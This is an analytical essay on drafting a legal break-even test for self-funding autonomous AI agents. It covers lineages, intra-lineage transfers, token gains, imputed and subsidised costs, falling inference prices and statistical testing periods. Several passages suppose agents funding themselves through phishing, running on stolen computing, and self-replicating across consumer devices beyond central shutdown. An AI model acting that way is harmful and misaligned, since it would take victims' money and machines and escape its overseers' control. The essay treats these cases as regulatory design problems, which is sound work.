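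The lineage best fits the purpose of the test because it persists when someone shuts down a copy. Testing the whole lineage can still give the wrong result. The developer in the example could add four copies that do the developer's own work for free. They would raise costs by $4,800 and turn the $3,000 surplus into a $1,800 loss, which the developer would cover in return for the work. The ten original copies would be as independent as before. An auditor could deal with this by leaving out copies that work for a sponsor.

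It is also unclear how far a lineage extends. Two strangers who each download Automaton start separate lineages, even though the code is the same, and treating these as one would make each person answerable for the other's agent. Agents descended from a common parent are a harder case because their finances may separate and later mix again. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studies Spore.fun, an experiment that began in December 2024, in which agents issue their own cryptocurrency tokens to pay for computing and create child agents when the tokens do well. Each child gets a new wallet, but the rules planned for one branch set aside a share of profits for the parent, and a failed agent's remaining money goes to a communal treasury. An auditor who looked only at the separate wallets would miss those connections.

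Using the accounts of the operator's whole business is the worst general rule of the four. If the complaint-answering company from the first section made its money selling shoes, all its agents would pass because shoes were selling well. The consultancy's losses in the table, meanwhile, conceal a profitable lineage. Business-wide accounts can also hide who is paying for what. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with Automaton's creator, Wen was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, agents were using them up within minutes, and he had maxed out his personal credit cards. Wen was reselling the credits if the agents paid for them and subsidizing the agents if they didn't. It is unclear from the summary which he was doing, and accounts that merged his finances with the agents' wouldn't show it either.

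By default, an auditor should probably test the whole lineage first, and then any branch that controls its own money. In the table, the four profitable copies would survive the loss of the other six, so a lineage should not escape the threshold merely because some of its copies lose money. But the auditor would have to count any free help a branch gets from the rest of the lineage as an expense. Otherwise, any instance that just collects payments for the others' work would appear to be highly profitable.

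### Payments inside the lineage cancel out

Accountants deal with a similar problem when one company owns several others. If a group owns a mill and a bakery, and the bakery buys $1 million of flour from the mill, the mill records a sale and the bakery records a cost. The group's consolidated accounts leave out both, because the group earns no revenue from the flour until an outsider buys the bread.

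Counting gifts between agents in the same lineage as revenue would overstate the lineage's net income as well as its sales. When one copy pays another for work and both record the payment, the extra revenue and the extra cost cancel out. But a parent's gift to a child is not a running cost in the usual sense, because it buys no inference, hosting or tools. If the child counts the gift as revenue, the lineage appears to have earned money it already had. Two copies with no customers and bills of $1,200 a month each could give each other $1,200 a month and both break even on paper, while their combined savings fell by $2,400 a month.

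In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) built a system whose copies routinely send each other money. Each node of their EternalSeedBox is a rented server that shares freely licensed videos and holds a Bitcoin wallet. Every twelve hours, fixed rules determine whether it extends its lease, creates a child or waits. With the default settings, a node creates a child only if it would still have 90 days of runway afterwards. It pays the child's first rent and then sends the child 40% of its remaining Bitcoin. A node with less than two days of runway sends all its Bitcoin to the richest live node it can find.

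In one simulation, Dogariu and Pouwelse gave the first node €10,000 and no income. The fleet spent this starting money on rent, growing to 33 nodes within the first 25 simulated days, and the last node expired on day 153. At the rent they quote, €98 per node per month, €10,000 pays for about 102 months of server time. That is about three months for each of the 33 nodes, close to the median node's lifespan of 90 days.

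A node's own wallet could give a different impression. A child would receive money soon after it started, and a rich node could receive more whenever a neighbour was about to expire. An auditor who counted these transfers as revenue could conclude that some nodes were doing well when nobody had bought anything from the fleet. Consolidated accounts would show zero revenue every month. (A second simulation did supply income, but Dogariu and Pouwelse set it at ten times the rent, partly because their test network lost about half the payments. It is no evidence that such a fleet could earn its keep.)

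### Sales, trading and tokens

Not all money from outside the lineage is revenue either. The test is meant to identify agents that would keep running after a sponsor left, so each kind of income can be judged by whether it would continue too. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), agents with their own wallets usually make money by trading, quoting prices at which they will buy and sell, selling inference and analysis, and launching tokens.

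Sales to strangers are the strongest candidates for revenue, because the buyers want the product and may not know or care who created the agent. But an agent with a single buyer depends on that buyer much as it would on a sponsor. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week through a platform's payment scheme. Strangers read the posts, but one company's rules determined whether the agent got paid. A drafter could limit how much of any one buyer's spending counts, though this would undercount the revenue of an agent with one large client that it could easily replace.

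Checking who the buyers are may be impractical. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, expects agents to sell services to each other for as little as $0.001, because machines can settle payments too small for a card company to process. At that price, $900 of monthly revenue would take 900,000 sales, and an auditor could only check a sample of them for buyers connected to the creator.

Realised trading gains, net of trading losses, should also count, because the agent can use them to pay a hosting bill without a sponsor's agreement. The main objection is that the trading capital may have come from a sponsor. But if a donor gave the invented agent $360,000 and the money earned 4% a year in interest, the agent would receive $1,200 a month, exactly its running costs, and would need no customers or further help. The original gift is not revenue, but the interest should be, because it continues after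 the donor has gone.

Gains count as revenue only if they belong to the agent. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a survey of agents in cryptocurrency investing, describes TrueNorth, which suggests trades and can help carry them out through users' wallets with their approval. Profits on those trades belong to the users, but any fee TrueNorth charged would be its revenue. Other projects in the survey, such as Axelrod, trade with money raised by selling a token to the public.

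Tokens are the most difficult item on the list, partly because the same token can produce several kinds of gain. When the price of a token an agent holds rises, the agent is richer on paper but has no more money for its bills. It may also be unable to sell at the quoted price, especially if it issued the token itself, because selling a large amount pushes the price down. Hu and Rong report that in May 2025 the original Spore.fun agent's token had a total market value of $1.1 million, while the agent's wallet held only about $114,000.

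The best argument for counting paper gains also comes from Spore.fun, where an agent could reproduce once its token reached a market value of $500,000, whether or not it had a surplus. Hu and Rong count 13 agents born in the second to fifth generations, none of which was still running by May 2025. This suggests that paper value can start copies but is a poor sign that they will last. For a break-even test, it seems better to count gains only when the agent sells.

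Selling a token the agent has issued resembles selling shares in a company. The buyers are strangers who pay voluntarily, but they are supplying capital. If that counted as revenue, almost any agent could pass in the month of its launch, so the proceeds should be treated as savings. The distinction weakens if an agent launches a new token every month and sells each one to new buyers, because launching tokens has then become its trade. Qu and colleagues say that most existing agents of this kind depend on a single source of income, typically such "meme coins". Proceeds from regular launches probably have to count as sales.

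*ClawCoin* notes that the same dollar balance buys more or less computing as prices change. If inference gets cheaper, the saving should not be recorded as revenue, because it already appears in the agent's lower bills and would be counted twice.

### Gifts, friends and other agents

One donor who pays all of an agent's bills is plainly a sponsor. If 120 people each give the invented agent $10 a month, it receives the same $1,200, but no single donor can stop it by withdrawing. A rule could count small recurring gifts from many people and exclude large ones, perhaps with a limit per donor of 5% of running costs, or $60 a month here. One-off gifts should be treated as savings, as should the $50,000 in Bitcoin that a chatbot called Truth Terminal received from the investor Marc Andreessen, whether one calls it a gift or, as Hu and Rong do, an investment.

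Purchases by the creator or the creator's friends are harder to classify. Friends may really want the service, and most small businesses begin with customers the owner knows. But a creator who might have used Automaton's "fund" command to add five dollars could instead buy a five-dollar poem from the agent, which would turn the gift into a sale. Company accounts disclose transactions with related parties separately for much the same reason. An auditor could count such purchases at the price strangers pay and treat the rest as a gift, but a friend who pays that price might not have bought anything from someone else's agent. Since the question is what would happen if the sponsor left, it is safer to exclude these purchases unless the friends have kept buying after the creator stopped being involved.

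Payments from agents outside the lineage should count like payments from people. Xu describes how one agent might hire another through a smart contract, a program on the ledger that holds the buyer's money and releases it when the seller proves that it has done the work. Ten agents from ten unconnected creators cannot all break even by selling only to each other, if each records its purchases as costs. Their inference and hosting bills take money out of the group, and no outside customer puts any in. One or two might make a surplus from the money that the other agents' creators supply, but so do many human businesses with heavily funded customers.

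### Crime and human help

Revenue should include the proceeds of crime, because an agent can pay its hosting bill with stolen money as easily as with earned money. If the law excluded those proceeds, an agent living on phishing could fall below the threshold while an agent earning the same amount from honest translation work met it, which would be absurd in a rule against dangerous agents. An agent can keep running on stolen money until someone takes it back, so the money should count even though it may not last once victims reclaim it or courts seize it. Counting it does not condone the theft, just as taxing illegal income does not condone the crime. The answer would change if meeting the threshold brought a benefit, such as permission to operate without an owner, because no one should be able to qualify for that by stealing.

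Many agents also need a person to open an account or do part of the work. Xu explains that banks ask for identity documents that agents don't have, and that even an agent operating through a shell company or trust depends on human directors or beneficiaries. Hu and Rong note that the social media platform X, where Spore.fun's agents found their audience, similarly required a verified phone number for accounts that used its developer tools. A person who holds an account for an agent may be able to close it or withdraw the money, which is a reason not to count income that passes through it as the agent's own.

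But excluding all such income would make the result depend on the payment method. An agent that sold translations for stablecoins would pass, but it would fail if the same customers paid through its owner's card account. A drafter could instead ask whether the owner has to keep doing anything for the agent to receive and spend the money. If the owner opened the account two years ago and has not touched it since, the income would probably continue, at least until the account was closed or the bank needed information from the owner. But if the owner must approve every withdrawal, the agent cannot pay its bills alone.

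Human work is easier to account for when the agent pays for it. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a service through which agents can hire people for physical tasks. If an agent charges $150 for a delivery and pays a courier $100, the whole $150 is revenue and the courier's fee is a cost. If the creator's brother makes the deliveries for free, he is in effect sponsoring the agent. The sale can still count as revenue, but the auditor should add what his work would have cost to the agent's expenses.

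### The invented agent under four definitions

Suppose the invented agent's monthly revenue of $1,500 consists of $900 in sales to strangers, $350 in purchases by the creator's friends, and $250 in unrealised gains on tokens the agent holds. Its running costs are still $1,200.

| What counts as revenue | Revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All three | $1,500 | Passes by $300 |
| Strangers and friends | $1,250 | Passes by $50 |
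| Strangers and token gains | $1,150 | Fails by $50 |
| Strangers only | $900 | Fails by $300 |

If the test is whether the agent could manage without its creator, the last row is the best one to use. The friends may well lose interest when the creator does, and the agent cannot pay bills with its token gains until it sells the tokens. If only sales to strangers count, the agent loses $300 a month, so savings of $900 would last three months.

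The broad definition also overstates how fast the agent could spread while the friends keep buying. Only $50 of the $300 monthly surplus is cash, so without selling tokens the agent would need 18 months to afford a copy instead of three. Even in the second row, the agent would fail if one friend cancelled a $60 order.

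## Counting the costs

The invented agent spends $1,200 a month, including $900 on inference and failed attempts, assuming it pays ordinary prices for everything. Real agents often run on an owner's subscription, a free server or a home computer, so two agents that do identical work can have very different bills. An auditor has to decide which expenses to count and how to value resources that an agent got free or at a discount.

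One rule settles most of these decisions: count whatever the agent would have to pay to keep going if the sponsor had left.

### What belongs on each line

Inference is the easiest cost to measure if the agent buys it from a provider, because the invoice shows the amount. A statute should require the total bill, because separate figures for inference and retries could count the same tokens twice. An agent that runs a downloadable model on a rented machine has no inference bill, because the rent covers both inference and hosting. The total is reliable in this case too, but any split between inference and hosting would be arbitrary.

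Failures can also cost money directly, through refunds or materials bought for a job the customer then rejected. An auditor who has already subtracted refunds from revenue should not count them again as costs.

When an agent shares a machine, the hosting cost to enter is the price of the smallest server that could hold the agent alone. Suppose an owner pays $400 a month for a server that runs the agent and nine other programs. A tenth of the bill is $40, but nobody would rent the agent a tenth of that server once the owner had gone. The agent would need its own server, at perhaps $100 a month.

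Tools and accounts include paid search, email, a phone number and a web address. Some of these bills come once a year, and an auditor should spread them over twelve months so that the agent doesn't fail the self-funding test just because one is due. Payment companies often deduct their fee before passing on a customer's payment. The auditor can record either the full payment and the fee, or only the amount the agent received, but subtracting the fee from the amount received would count it twice.

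Qu and colleagues leave four other possible costs out of their inequality: set-up, training, human help and hardware that someone already owns.

Set-up costs are usually paid only once. If it cost $900 to start a copy of the hypothetical agent, that $900 is not part of the cost of keeping the copy running. But if hosting companies keep closing the agent's accounts, and it spends $300 on replacements every two months, those replacements are a running cost of $150 a month.

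The company that trained the model recovers the expense, if it does, through the price of inference, so an auditor who added a share of the training cost would charge the agent twice. An agent that uses a downloadable model gets the training free, and nobody can withdraw the copy it already holds. An auditor should count training costs only when the agent has to keep retraining its model to stay employable.

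Human help counts as a cost if the agent would stop running without it. An owner who reads the agent's logs out of curiosity adds nothing to the costs. If an owner spends two hours a month getting the agent back into locked accounts, and the agent could hire someone to do this at $40 an hour, the help adds about $80 a month. Some help has no hourly rate, such as an owner's approval of every withdrawal. The rule should treat an agent that needs this kind of help as sponsored, even if its income exceeds its costs.

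The owner of a computer has already paid for it, so running an agent on it costs the owner little more than the electricity. But the owner can unplug or sell the computer, and the agent would then have to rent a server, so the agent's cost should again be entered as $100.

### One more hour, one more month

People who argue that agents are cheap to run often mean the marginal cost, which is the cost of one more hour, while people who think agents are expensive tend to include everything ever spent on them. Which costs are counted can decide whether an agent qualifies as self-funding. Suppose the invented agent's developer spent 150 hours building it, valued at $60 an hour, and expects it to last 18 months. Spread over those months, the development time comes to $500 a month and the $900 set-up cost to $50 a month.

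| Measure | What it includes | Dollars per month | If revenue is $1,000 | If revenue is $1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more hour, round the clock | Inference, retries, payment fees | 950 | Passes | Passes |
| Keeping going for the month | The same, plus hosting, tools and accounts | 1,200 | Fails | Passes |
| Full cost | The same, plus set-up and development | 1,750 | Fails | Fails |

The second measure suits a test of whether an agent can survive without a sponsor. An agent with $1,000 of revenue can cover the cost of each extra hour of work but not its hosting bill. One with $1,500 can cover both and run indefinitely, even if it never repays its developer. Airlines make a similar calculation when they keep flying an old plane because ticket sales cover the fuel, crew and maintenance, even if the route will never repay the price of the plane.

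Full cost is still the right measure for an investor deciding whether to build such an agent. It would be a strange measure for a regulator, because the more money a developer had wasted on an agent, the longer the agent would stay below the threshold.

Hourly figures can also omit some costs. Qu and colleagues cite an operating cost of about a dollar an hour for one model, MiniMax M2.5, in some configurations, or about $730 a month if it runs around the clock. A break-even test using that figure would have to add whatever it leaves out, such as accounts and payment fees.

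### Why cash paid is a poor measure

Adding up what an agent paid can greatly understate its costs. *The 105× Subscription Leverage* (Bob, 2026), a blog post written in the voice of an AI agent, describes running about 54 sessions a day on a subscription that costs $200 a month. At the provider's per-token prices, a long working session would cost roughly $26, and a short one to check email or post on social media would cost about $5. The month's work would cost about $21,000, or 105 times the subscription price.

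Bob had no token logs and says the estimate could be off by 50% in either direction. Even at half the estimate, the ratio would be above 50. The post concludes that an agent only has to cover its subscription to sustain itself, so each of the 113 pieces of work it finished in a month (mostly code changes that others accepted) has to be worth $1.77. But the post counts developers' saved time as part of that value, and saved time brings in no money unless someone pays for it. Without customers, the agent could not cover even its $200 monthly subscription.

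The right cost is $200 if the agent could keep paying for the subscription after its owner left. If the plan is open only to human customers, or the provider would close the account on discovering that no human was behind it, the agent would have to buy tokens at the listed price, and the right cost is $21,000. For the invented agent, replacing $900 of inference and retries with a $200 plan would reduce running costs from $1,200 to $500, so an auditor would need to establish whether the agent could keep the plan before doing any arithmetic.

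Cash is useless as a measure when an agent steals computing. An agent that runs on other people's machines without permission pays for neither hosting nor inference, so it breaks even without earning anything.

Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from Anthropic, report that small AI models may be months away from being able to spread by themselves across cheap consumer devices. They expect the number of copies to double over days, which is slow for malicious software but much faster than the three months that the invented, self-funding lineage takes. They also point out that no one could shut down such a population from a central point.

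### Imputed cost and its price

The usual remedy is to count an imputed cost, the market price of any resource the agent got free, below cost or by theft. This works well for gifts but badly for theft. Suppose the invented agent earns $500 a month and pays $300 of its costs, but how it gets the other $900 of inference and retries varies from case to case.

| How the agent gets its inference | Cash accounts | With imputed cost | If the sponsor left |
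|---|---|---|---|
| Buys it | Fails by $700 | Fails by $700 | Runs until its savings are gone |
| A sponsor gives it | Passes by $200 | Fails by $700 | Loses its inference and stops |
| From a free offer open to anyone | Passes by $200 | Fails by $700 | Runs until the provider changes the offer |
| Steals it | Passes by $200 | Fails by $700 | Runs until someone cuts off the supply |

Imputed cost gives the right answer for the agent with a generous sponsor but the wrong one for the agent that steals its resources. The accounts show the second agent losing $700 a month and apparently close to collapse, when it is saving $200 a month and depends on nobody's goodwill. In general, imputed cost understates how far an agent using free resources funds itself, and the error is largest when there is no sponsor.

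It also treats two kinds of theft differently. If an agent stole $900 in cash and bought inference with it, its revenue and costs would each rise by $900, assuming that the law counts criminal proceeds as revenue, and it would have a surplus of $200. An agent that stole the inference directly should get the same result, so an auditor who enters stolen computing as a cost should also enter it as income in kind. The two entries cancel out, and the agent again passes by $200.

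An agent that steals everything it uses and earns nothing has neither a surplus nor a deficit, so whether it meets the threshold depends on whether the statute requires revenue to equal costs or to exceed them. A drafter shouldn't let such an agent escape the legal duty on that detail. It would be simpler to apply the duty to any agent that runs on stolen computing, without calculating its revenue and costs.

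Free offers fall between gifts and theft. If an agent could sign up for an offer without its owner's help, an auditor could reasonably record the cost as zero, at least until the provider withdraws the offer. If the offer depends on the owner's identity, it is a gift from the owner as well as the provider.

Even for gifts, the market price can be hard to choose. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of token pricing, lists input prices from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens, a 15,000-fold difference. A sponsor with spare capacity may give an agent the most expensive model for work that a cheap one could do. People also use more of a thing when it is free. Bob estimates that most of the productive work happens in the first 20 of the day's 54 sessions, which suggests that an agent paying by the token would drop many of the others. Multiplying everything it used by the listed price would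 overstate what it needs to survive. A better estimate would assume the cheapest model and the least use that would keep its customers.

This takes judgment, and an auditor might have to rerun some of the agent's past jobs on a cheaper model to see whether the results are acceptable.

### How microfinance lenders count subsidy

Microfinance institutions, which make small loans to poor people, have faced a similar problem for decades. Many receive grants, cheap loans and free help, and their donors want to know whether the lenders could operate without this support. The field has two standard ratios. Operational self-sufficiency divides revenue from the business by the expenses the lender paid. Financial self-sufficiency divides the same revenue by those expenses plus adjustments for subsidy. A lender breaks even on either measure at 100%.

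*Measuring Results of Microfinance Institutions* (Rosenberg 2009) lists three main adjustments. The first replaces the interest on a cheap loan with the market rate. The second adds the market cost of things the lender got free or at a discount, such as donated computers or a manager's services. This is very close to imputed cost. The third allows for inflation, which reduces the real value of the lender's money.

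Suppose the invented agent earns $1,150 a month, pays $1,100 in cash costs, and receives $100 of hosting from a sponsor. Its operational ratio, which counts only the cash costs, is about 105%. Its financial ratio also counts the hosting, for total costs of $1,200, and is about 96%. An auditor would therefore call the agent self-funding only if they used the operational ratio.

The Subsidy Dependence Index, which the economist Jacob Yaron proposed in 1992, measures how large the dependence is. Schreiner and Yaron (1999), in *The Subsidy Dependence Index and Recent Attempts to Adjust It*, write it as subsidy divided by revenue from lending:

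$$\text{SDI} = \frac{mE + A(m-c) + K - P}{L \times i}.$$

In the numerator, $E$ is the lender's average equity and $m$ is the rate society could have earned on that money elsewhere. $A$ is the average amount the lender owes to public lenders and $c$ is the interest rate it pays them, so $A(m-c)$ is the value of getting those loans cheaply. $K$ covers grants that the lender recorded as revenue and expenses that others paid on its behalf, and $P$ is its reported profit. The denominator is the average loan portfolio $L$ times the yield $i$ it earns.

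In their example, a lender reports a profit of 200 on lending revenue of 420, but that profit counts a grant of 400 as revenue and leaves out 100 of expenses that others paid. Its average equity of 1,100 has an opportunity cost of 110 at 10%, and its cheap public loans save it another 10. Its subsidy is therefore $110 + 10 + 500 - 200 = 420$, which equals its lending revenue, so the index is 1.00. To do without subsidy, the lender would have to increase its revenue from borrowers by 100%, for instance by raising its yield from 40% to 80%. A negative index would mean that it could repay society and still break even.

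An index of this kind would give a regulator more information than a pass or a fail. The invented agent with free hosting has a cash surplus of $50 and a $100 subsidy. Without the subsidy, it would lose $50 on revenue of $1,150, and it would have to raise its prices by a little over 4%, without losing customers, to break even. An agent that needed to raise its prices by 400% would also fail, but it would be much further from funding itself.

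But only some terms should carry over. $K$ fits, because a sponsor who pays an agent's expenses can stop. A cheap loan matters if the lender can call it in. The charge on equity does not fit, because it measures what the public gave up by putting money into the institution. Schreiner argues in *How To Measure The Subsidy Received By A Development Finance Institution* that the index even understates subsidy, since past gifts have a cost for as long as the institution uses them. That is sensible for a government deciding where to spend its money. But for an agent that once received $32,100 from a donor, a 10% charge would add about $270 a month in costs that the agent never has to pay.

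Microfinance also shows the risk of counting gifts as revenue. According to MicroCapital, the index equals the inverse of the financial self-sufficiency ratio, minus one, plus donations divided by revenue. The last term corrects for donations that the ratio has treated as income. Such donations may partly explain why *Determining the self sufficiency of microfinance institutions* concludes that the ratio often overstates lenders' self-sufficiency. If a break-even test excludes a sponsor's gifts from revenue, the term disappears and the two measures agree.

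An organisation's commercial appearance does not show how much subsidy it receives. *The Microfinance Business Model* estimates that the median institution receives five cents of subsidy per dollar lent, while the average is 13 cents because a few receive much more. Subsidy per borrower was substantially higher at commercial microfinance banks than at nongovernmental organisations. An agent with a professional website and paying customers may likewise receive large subsidies from its owner.

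The difference in incentives may be the biggest obstacle to borrowing from microfinance. Rosenberg notes that lenders usually report their own in-kind subsidies and that outsiders have difficulty checking them. A lender that wants to look independent has a reason to understate these subsidies. If passing a break-even test brings legal duties, an AI agent's operator would instead have a reason to overstate them, and could keep the agent below the threshold by claiming that free inference was worth $21,000 a month. This is another argument for imputing costs at the price of the cheapest adequate replacement and requiring the operator to prove any higher figure.

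### What falling prices do to the line

An agent can also cross the threshold because its costs fall. In the research group Epoch AI's article *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach each score at different dates, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill.

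A 13-fold fall in price would cut the invented agent's $900 of inference and retries to about $69. Its other $300 of costs would stay the same, so its total running costs would drop from $1,200 to about $369. With a steady income of $400, the agent would fail the test by $800 this year and pass it by $31 next year, with no gain in skill. If the price fell by the same percentage each month, the agent would pass after a little over ten months.

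Other estimates differ. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures the change in price per token from January 2025 to July 2026 in two ways. Tracking each model's own listed price gives a fall of only about 7% a year. Adjusting for the quality of the models on sale gives a fall of about 40%, because new, more capable models arrived at prices close to those of the models they surpassed.

| Yearly fall in price | Inference and retries after a year | Total running costs | Agent earning $400 |
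|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (same models, Zhu) | $839 | $1,139 | Fails by $739 |
| 40% (adjusted for quality, Zhu) | $540 | $840 | Fails by $440 |
| 4.7-fold (older performance levels, Roodman and Bye) | $191 | $491 | Fails by $91 |
| 13-fold (average, Roodman and Bye) | $69 | $369 | Passes by $31 |
| 75-fold (newest performance levels, Roodman and Bye) | $12 | $312 | Passes by $88 |

The estimates differ partly because they describe different buyers. The 7% estimate roughly fits an agent that never changes its model. Roodman and Bye's estimate is closer for an agent that always switches to the cheapest adequate model, which takes little skill. But they also find that the fall slows as a performance level ages, from 75-fold a year when the level is new to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The invented agent's small online jobs may need only a level that models reached some time ago. At the slower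 rate, the agent earning $400 would take about 17 months to break even.

Benchmarks may also overstate the saving on paid work. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article commented that finishing an open-ended job requires retries, checking and often a human's approval, and expected these costs to fall much more slowly. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task but could not establish whether it had fallen or risen. This is weak evidence either way, because the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026 and the data covered few of the models that were cheapest for their ability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. The $369 figure is therefore more useful as an illustration than as a forecast for any particular agent.

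The assumption of a steady $400 is also generous. Competing agents get the same cheap inference, and if they pass the savings on to customers, the price of the agent's work will fall too. An agent whose revenue fell as fast as its total costs would still earn only a third of what it needed. Another reader asked how much of the price fall came from investors covering AI companies' losses. An auditor needn't adjust for that, since any customer can buy at the listed price, but if the investors stopped doing so, many agents could drop below the threshold at once.

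Cheaper inference has a larger effect on agents that already pass the test than on those that have only just passed. The agent that has just crossed the line, with a surplus of $31, would need 29 months to save the $900 for a copy. If the invented agent kept its original $1,500 of revenue while its costs fell to $369, its surplus would be $1,131 and it could buy a copy every 24 days instead of every three months, but its test result would be the same.

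### Whether to index the threshold

Falling prices could bring thousands of small agents under a law written for a few. To guard against this, a legislature could calculate costs at the prices of the year it passed the law. The agent earning $400 would then stay below the threshold until its revenue tripled.

The indexed rule would defeat the purpose of the test. An agent with $1,100 of revenue and $369 of current costs needs no sponsor and can buy a copy about every 37 days, yet it would fail the indexed rule by $100. Whether an agent can pay its bills depends on today's prices, which an ordinary break-even test already uses.

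Indexing the threshold would also require choosing a price index, and that choice could matter more than anything else in the rule. The United States Bureau of Labor Statistics prices software in the consumer price index by following the same products over time, without the kind of quality adjustment Zhu uses. That method would miss most of the fall in inference prices. Using Epoch AI's estimate would reduce the inference part of the threshold by 92% in a year. Even Zhu's quality-adjusted index moves in steps as new models arrive. Two months in 2025 account for half its decline, and it did not fall between January and July 2026.

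To reduce the burden on harmless agents, the legislature could keep current prices and make the duties lighter, or exempt agents whose surplus is too small to pay for a copy within a reasonable time. The exemption would need updating as the cost of starting a copy changed. An index of token prices would be a poor guide to that cost, which consists largely of accounts, deposits and set-up.

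## Choosing the period, the margin and the treatment of savings

So far, the invented agent has earned $1,500 and spent $1,200 every month, so an auditor would reach the same result from one month of accounts as from ten years. Real income varies, so a statute has to specify how many months the auditor should add together. The result over a short period often depends on luck, but a long period gives the agent time to spread before anyone has reached a decision.

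### How often luck decides the result

Suppose the invented agent's surplus still averages $300 a month but varies with a standard deviation of $900, so that about two thirds of its months fall between a loss of $600 and a surplus of $1,200. Suppose also that the months are independent and follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. Over $n$ months, the expected surplus is $300n$, but the standard deviation grows only to $900\sqrt{n}$, because good and bad months partly cancel out. The chance of a loss over the whole period is

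$$P(\text{loss}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{300n}{900\sqrt{n}}\right) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt{n}}{3}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $x$.

| Period | Chance that the agent shows a loss | Copies by the end, at one per agent every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 37% | 1 |
| 3 months | 28% | 2 |
| 6 months | 21% | 4 |
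| 12 months | 12% | 16 |
| 24 months | 5% | About 50, where customers run out |

The bell curve is symmetrical, so the opposite mistake is equally likely. An agent that loses $300 a month on average, and would stop without a sponsor, passes the test in 37% of months, 28% of quarters and 12% of years.

A twelve-month test is therefore much more accurate than a one-month test, but there may already be 16 copies to find by the time it ends. Collecting and checking the records delays the decision further. If this takes another three months, a three-month test leads to a decision at month six, with four copies running, and a twelve-month test at month 15, with 32.

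An auditor who tests the whole lineage gets more evidence as it grows. On the schedule in the table, one agent runs in the first quarter, then two, four and eight, so the lineage produces 45 monthly results in its first year. If these results were all independent, the chance of a mistaken loss over the year would be about 1%. But more than half of them come from the last quarter, when eight copies are already running. They are also unlikely to be independent, since copies that sell the same service with the same model tend to have bad months together.

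One agent's results in consecutive months are also correlated, because a customer who leaves in March is usually still gone in April. If half of each month's good or bad luck carried over into the next month, and the monthly spread stayed the same, the chance of a loss over a year would be about 24% instead of 12%.

The bell curve doesn't fit agents that live on rare windfalls. Suppose the invented agent launched tokens instead of doing small jobs, losing $200 in a typical month but making $5,800 in about one month in twelve. It would still average $300 a month. A one-month test would show a loss 92% of the time, and a twelve-month test would show a loss in the roughly 35% of years with no successful launch.

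For agents very close to breaking even, no practical period is long enough. If the average surplus were $50 a month with the same spread, an auditor would need about 73 years of accounts to reduce the chance of wrongly finding a loss to 5%. An agent that exactly breaks even on average will pass half the time, however long the auditor waits. Some agents will therefore meet the test by chance, so the law should attach to it only a duty that a legislature can tolerate imposing on the wrong agent.

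### What a margin can do

A drafter might try to correct for luck by moving the threshold. Suppose the law covered any agent whose revenue was at least 80% of its running costs. The invented agent costs $3,600 to run over three months, so it would be covered unless it lost more than $720 in that time. The chance of excluding it would fall from 28% to 15%, but the chance of covering the agent that loses $300 a month would rise from 28% to 45%. A threshold of 120% would instead exclude the profitable agent 45% of the time and cover the unprofitable one 15% of the time.

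A margin reduces either false passes or missed agents by increasing the other, so the right margin depends on how much harm each mistake does. If passing means that the owner must file a form with a name and address, a false pass wastes an afternoon, while a missed agent has another three months to multiply. That favours a threshold below 100%. The threshold should be higher, or the period longer, if passing means that the police switch the agent off.

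Repeated testing matters at least as much as the margin, and drafters could easily overlook it. If an auditor checks every month and a single pass is enough, the agent that loses $300 a month has a 99.6% chance of passing at least once in a year. With quarterly checks, the chance is still 73%. The law would cover nearly every agent with volatile income, and the break-even condition would have almost no effect. If an agent's status instead changed with each month's result, the profitable invented agent would enter or leave coverage about five times a year.

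A simple solution is to make the status harder to lose than to gain. An agent could come under the law after passing a three-month test and leave only after failing a twelve-month one. This would keep some unprofitable agents under the law for too long, but their owners could at least plan ahead.

### How other laws and standards choose

Tax authorities, statisticians, benefit offices and company auditors have to decide from uneven accounts whether someone is really making money. Four of their tests show how widely the choices vary.

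| Test | Period | Margin | What the result does |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hobby-loss rule | Three of five years; two of seven for horses | Any profit | Creates a presumption that the owner runs the activity for profit |
| EU market test | Usually at least three years | Sales above half of production costs | Helps decide whether a government-controlled body counts as part of government |
| US disability test | Monthly average over a stretch of similar work | Earnings above $1,690 a month in 2026 | Ordinarily shows that a person can do substantial work |
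| Going-concern assessment | At least the next twelve months | No fixed figure | Leads an auditor to a conclusion about whether a company can continue |

The length of the period depends on the type of business. Horse breeders get seven years because a foal takes years to become a racehorse. A US appeals court, in an opinion available on Justia, called breeding a "long-cycle operation of recognized uncertainty". An AI agent can change its customers, prices and model in a day, and the invented agent can pay for a copy in three months, so the same reasoning supports a much shorter period for agents.

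A long average can also hide a recent change. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) regulation *§ 404.1574a. When and how we will average your earnings* gives the example of a temporary secretary who earned $285 in each of January and February 1997, then $525 in March after getting a better position. The limit was $500, and averaging all three months would give $365 and keep her below it. But SSA starts a new averaging period when someone's work or earnings change significantly, so she was over the limit from March.

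An agent test needs a similar rule. If the invented agent lost $300 a month for nine months, then switched to a cheaper model and made $600 a month for three, it would have a loss of $900 for the year but a surplus of $1,800 for the last quarter. The last quarter is much better evidence of what the agent will do next. The statute should list the changes that start a new period, such as a new model or line of business. Otherwise, an operator could start a new period by declaring a change whenever the agent was about to meet the threshold.

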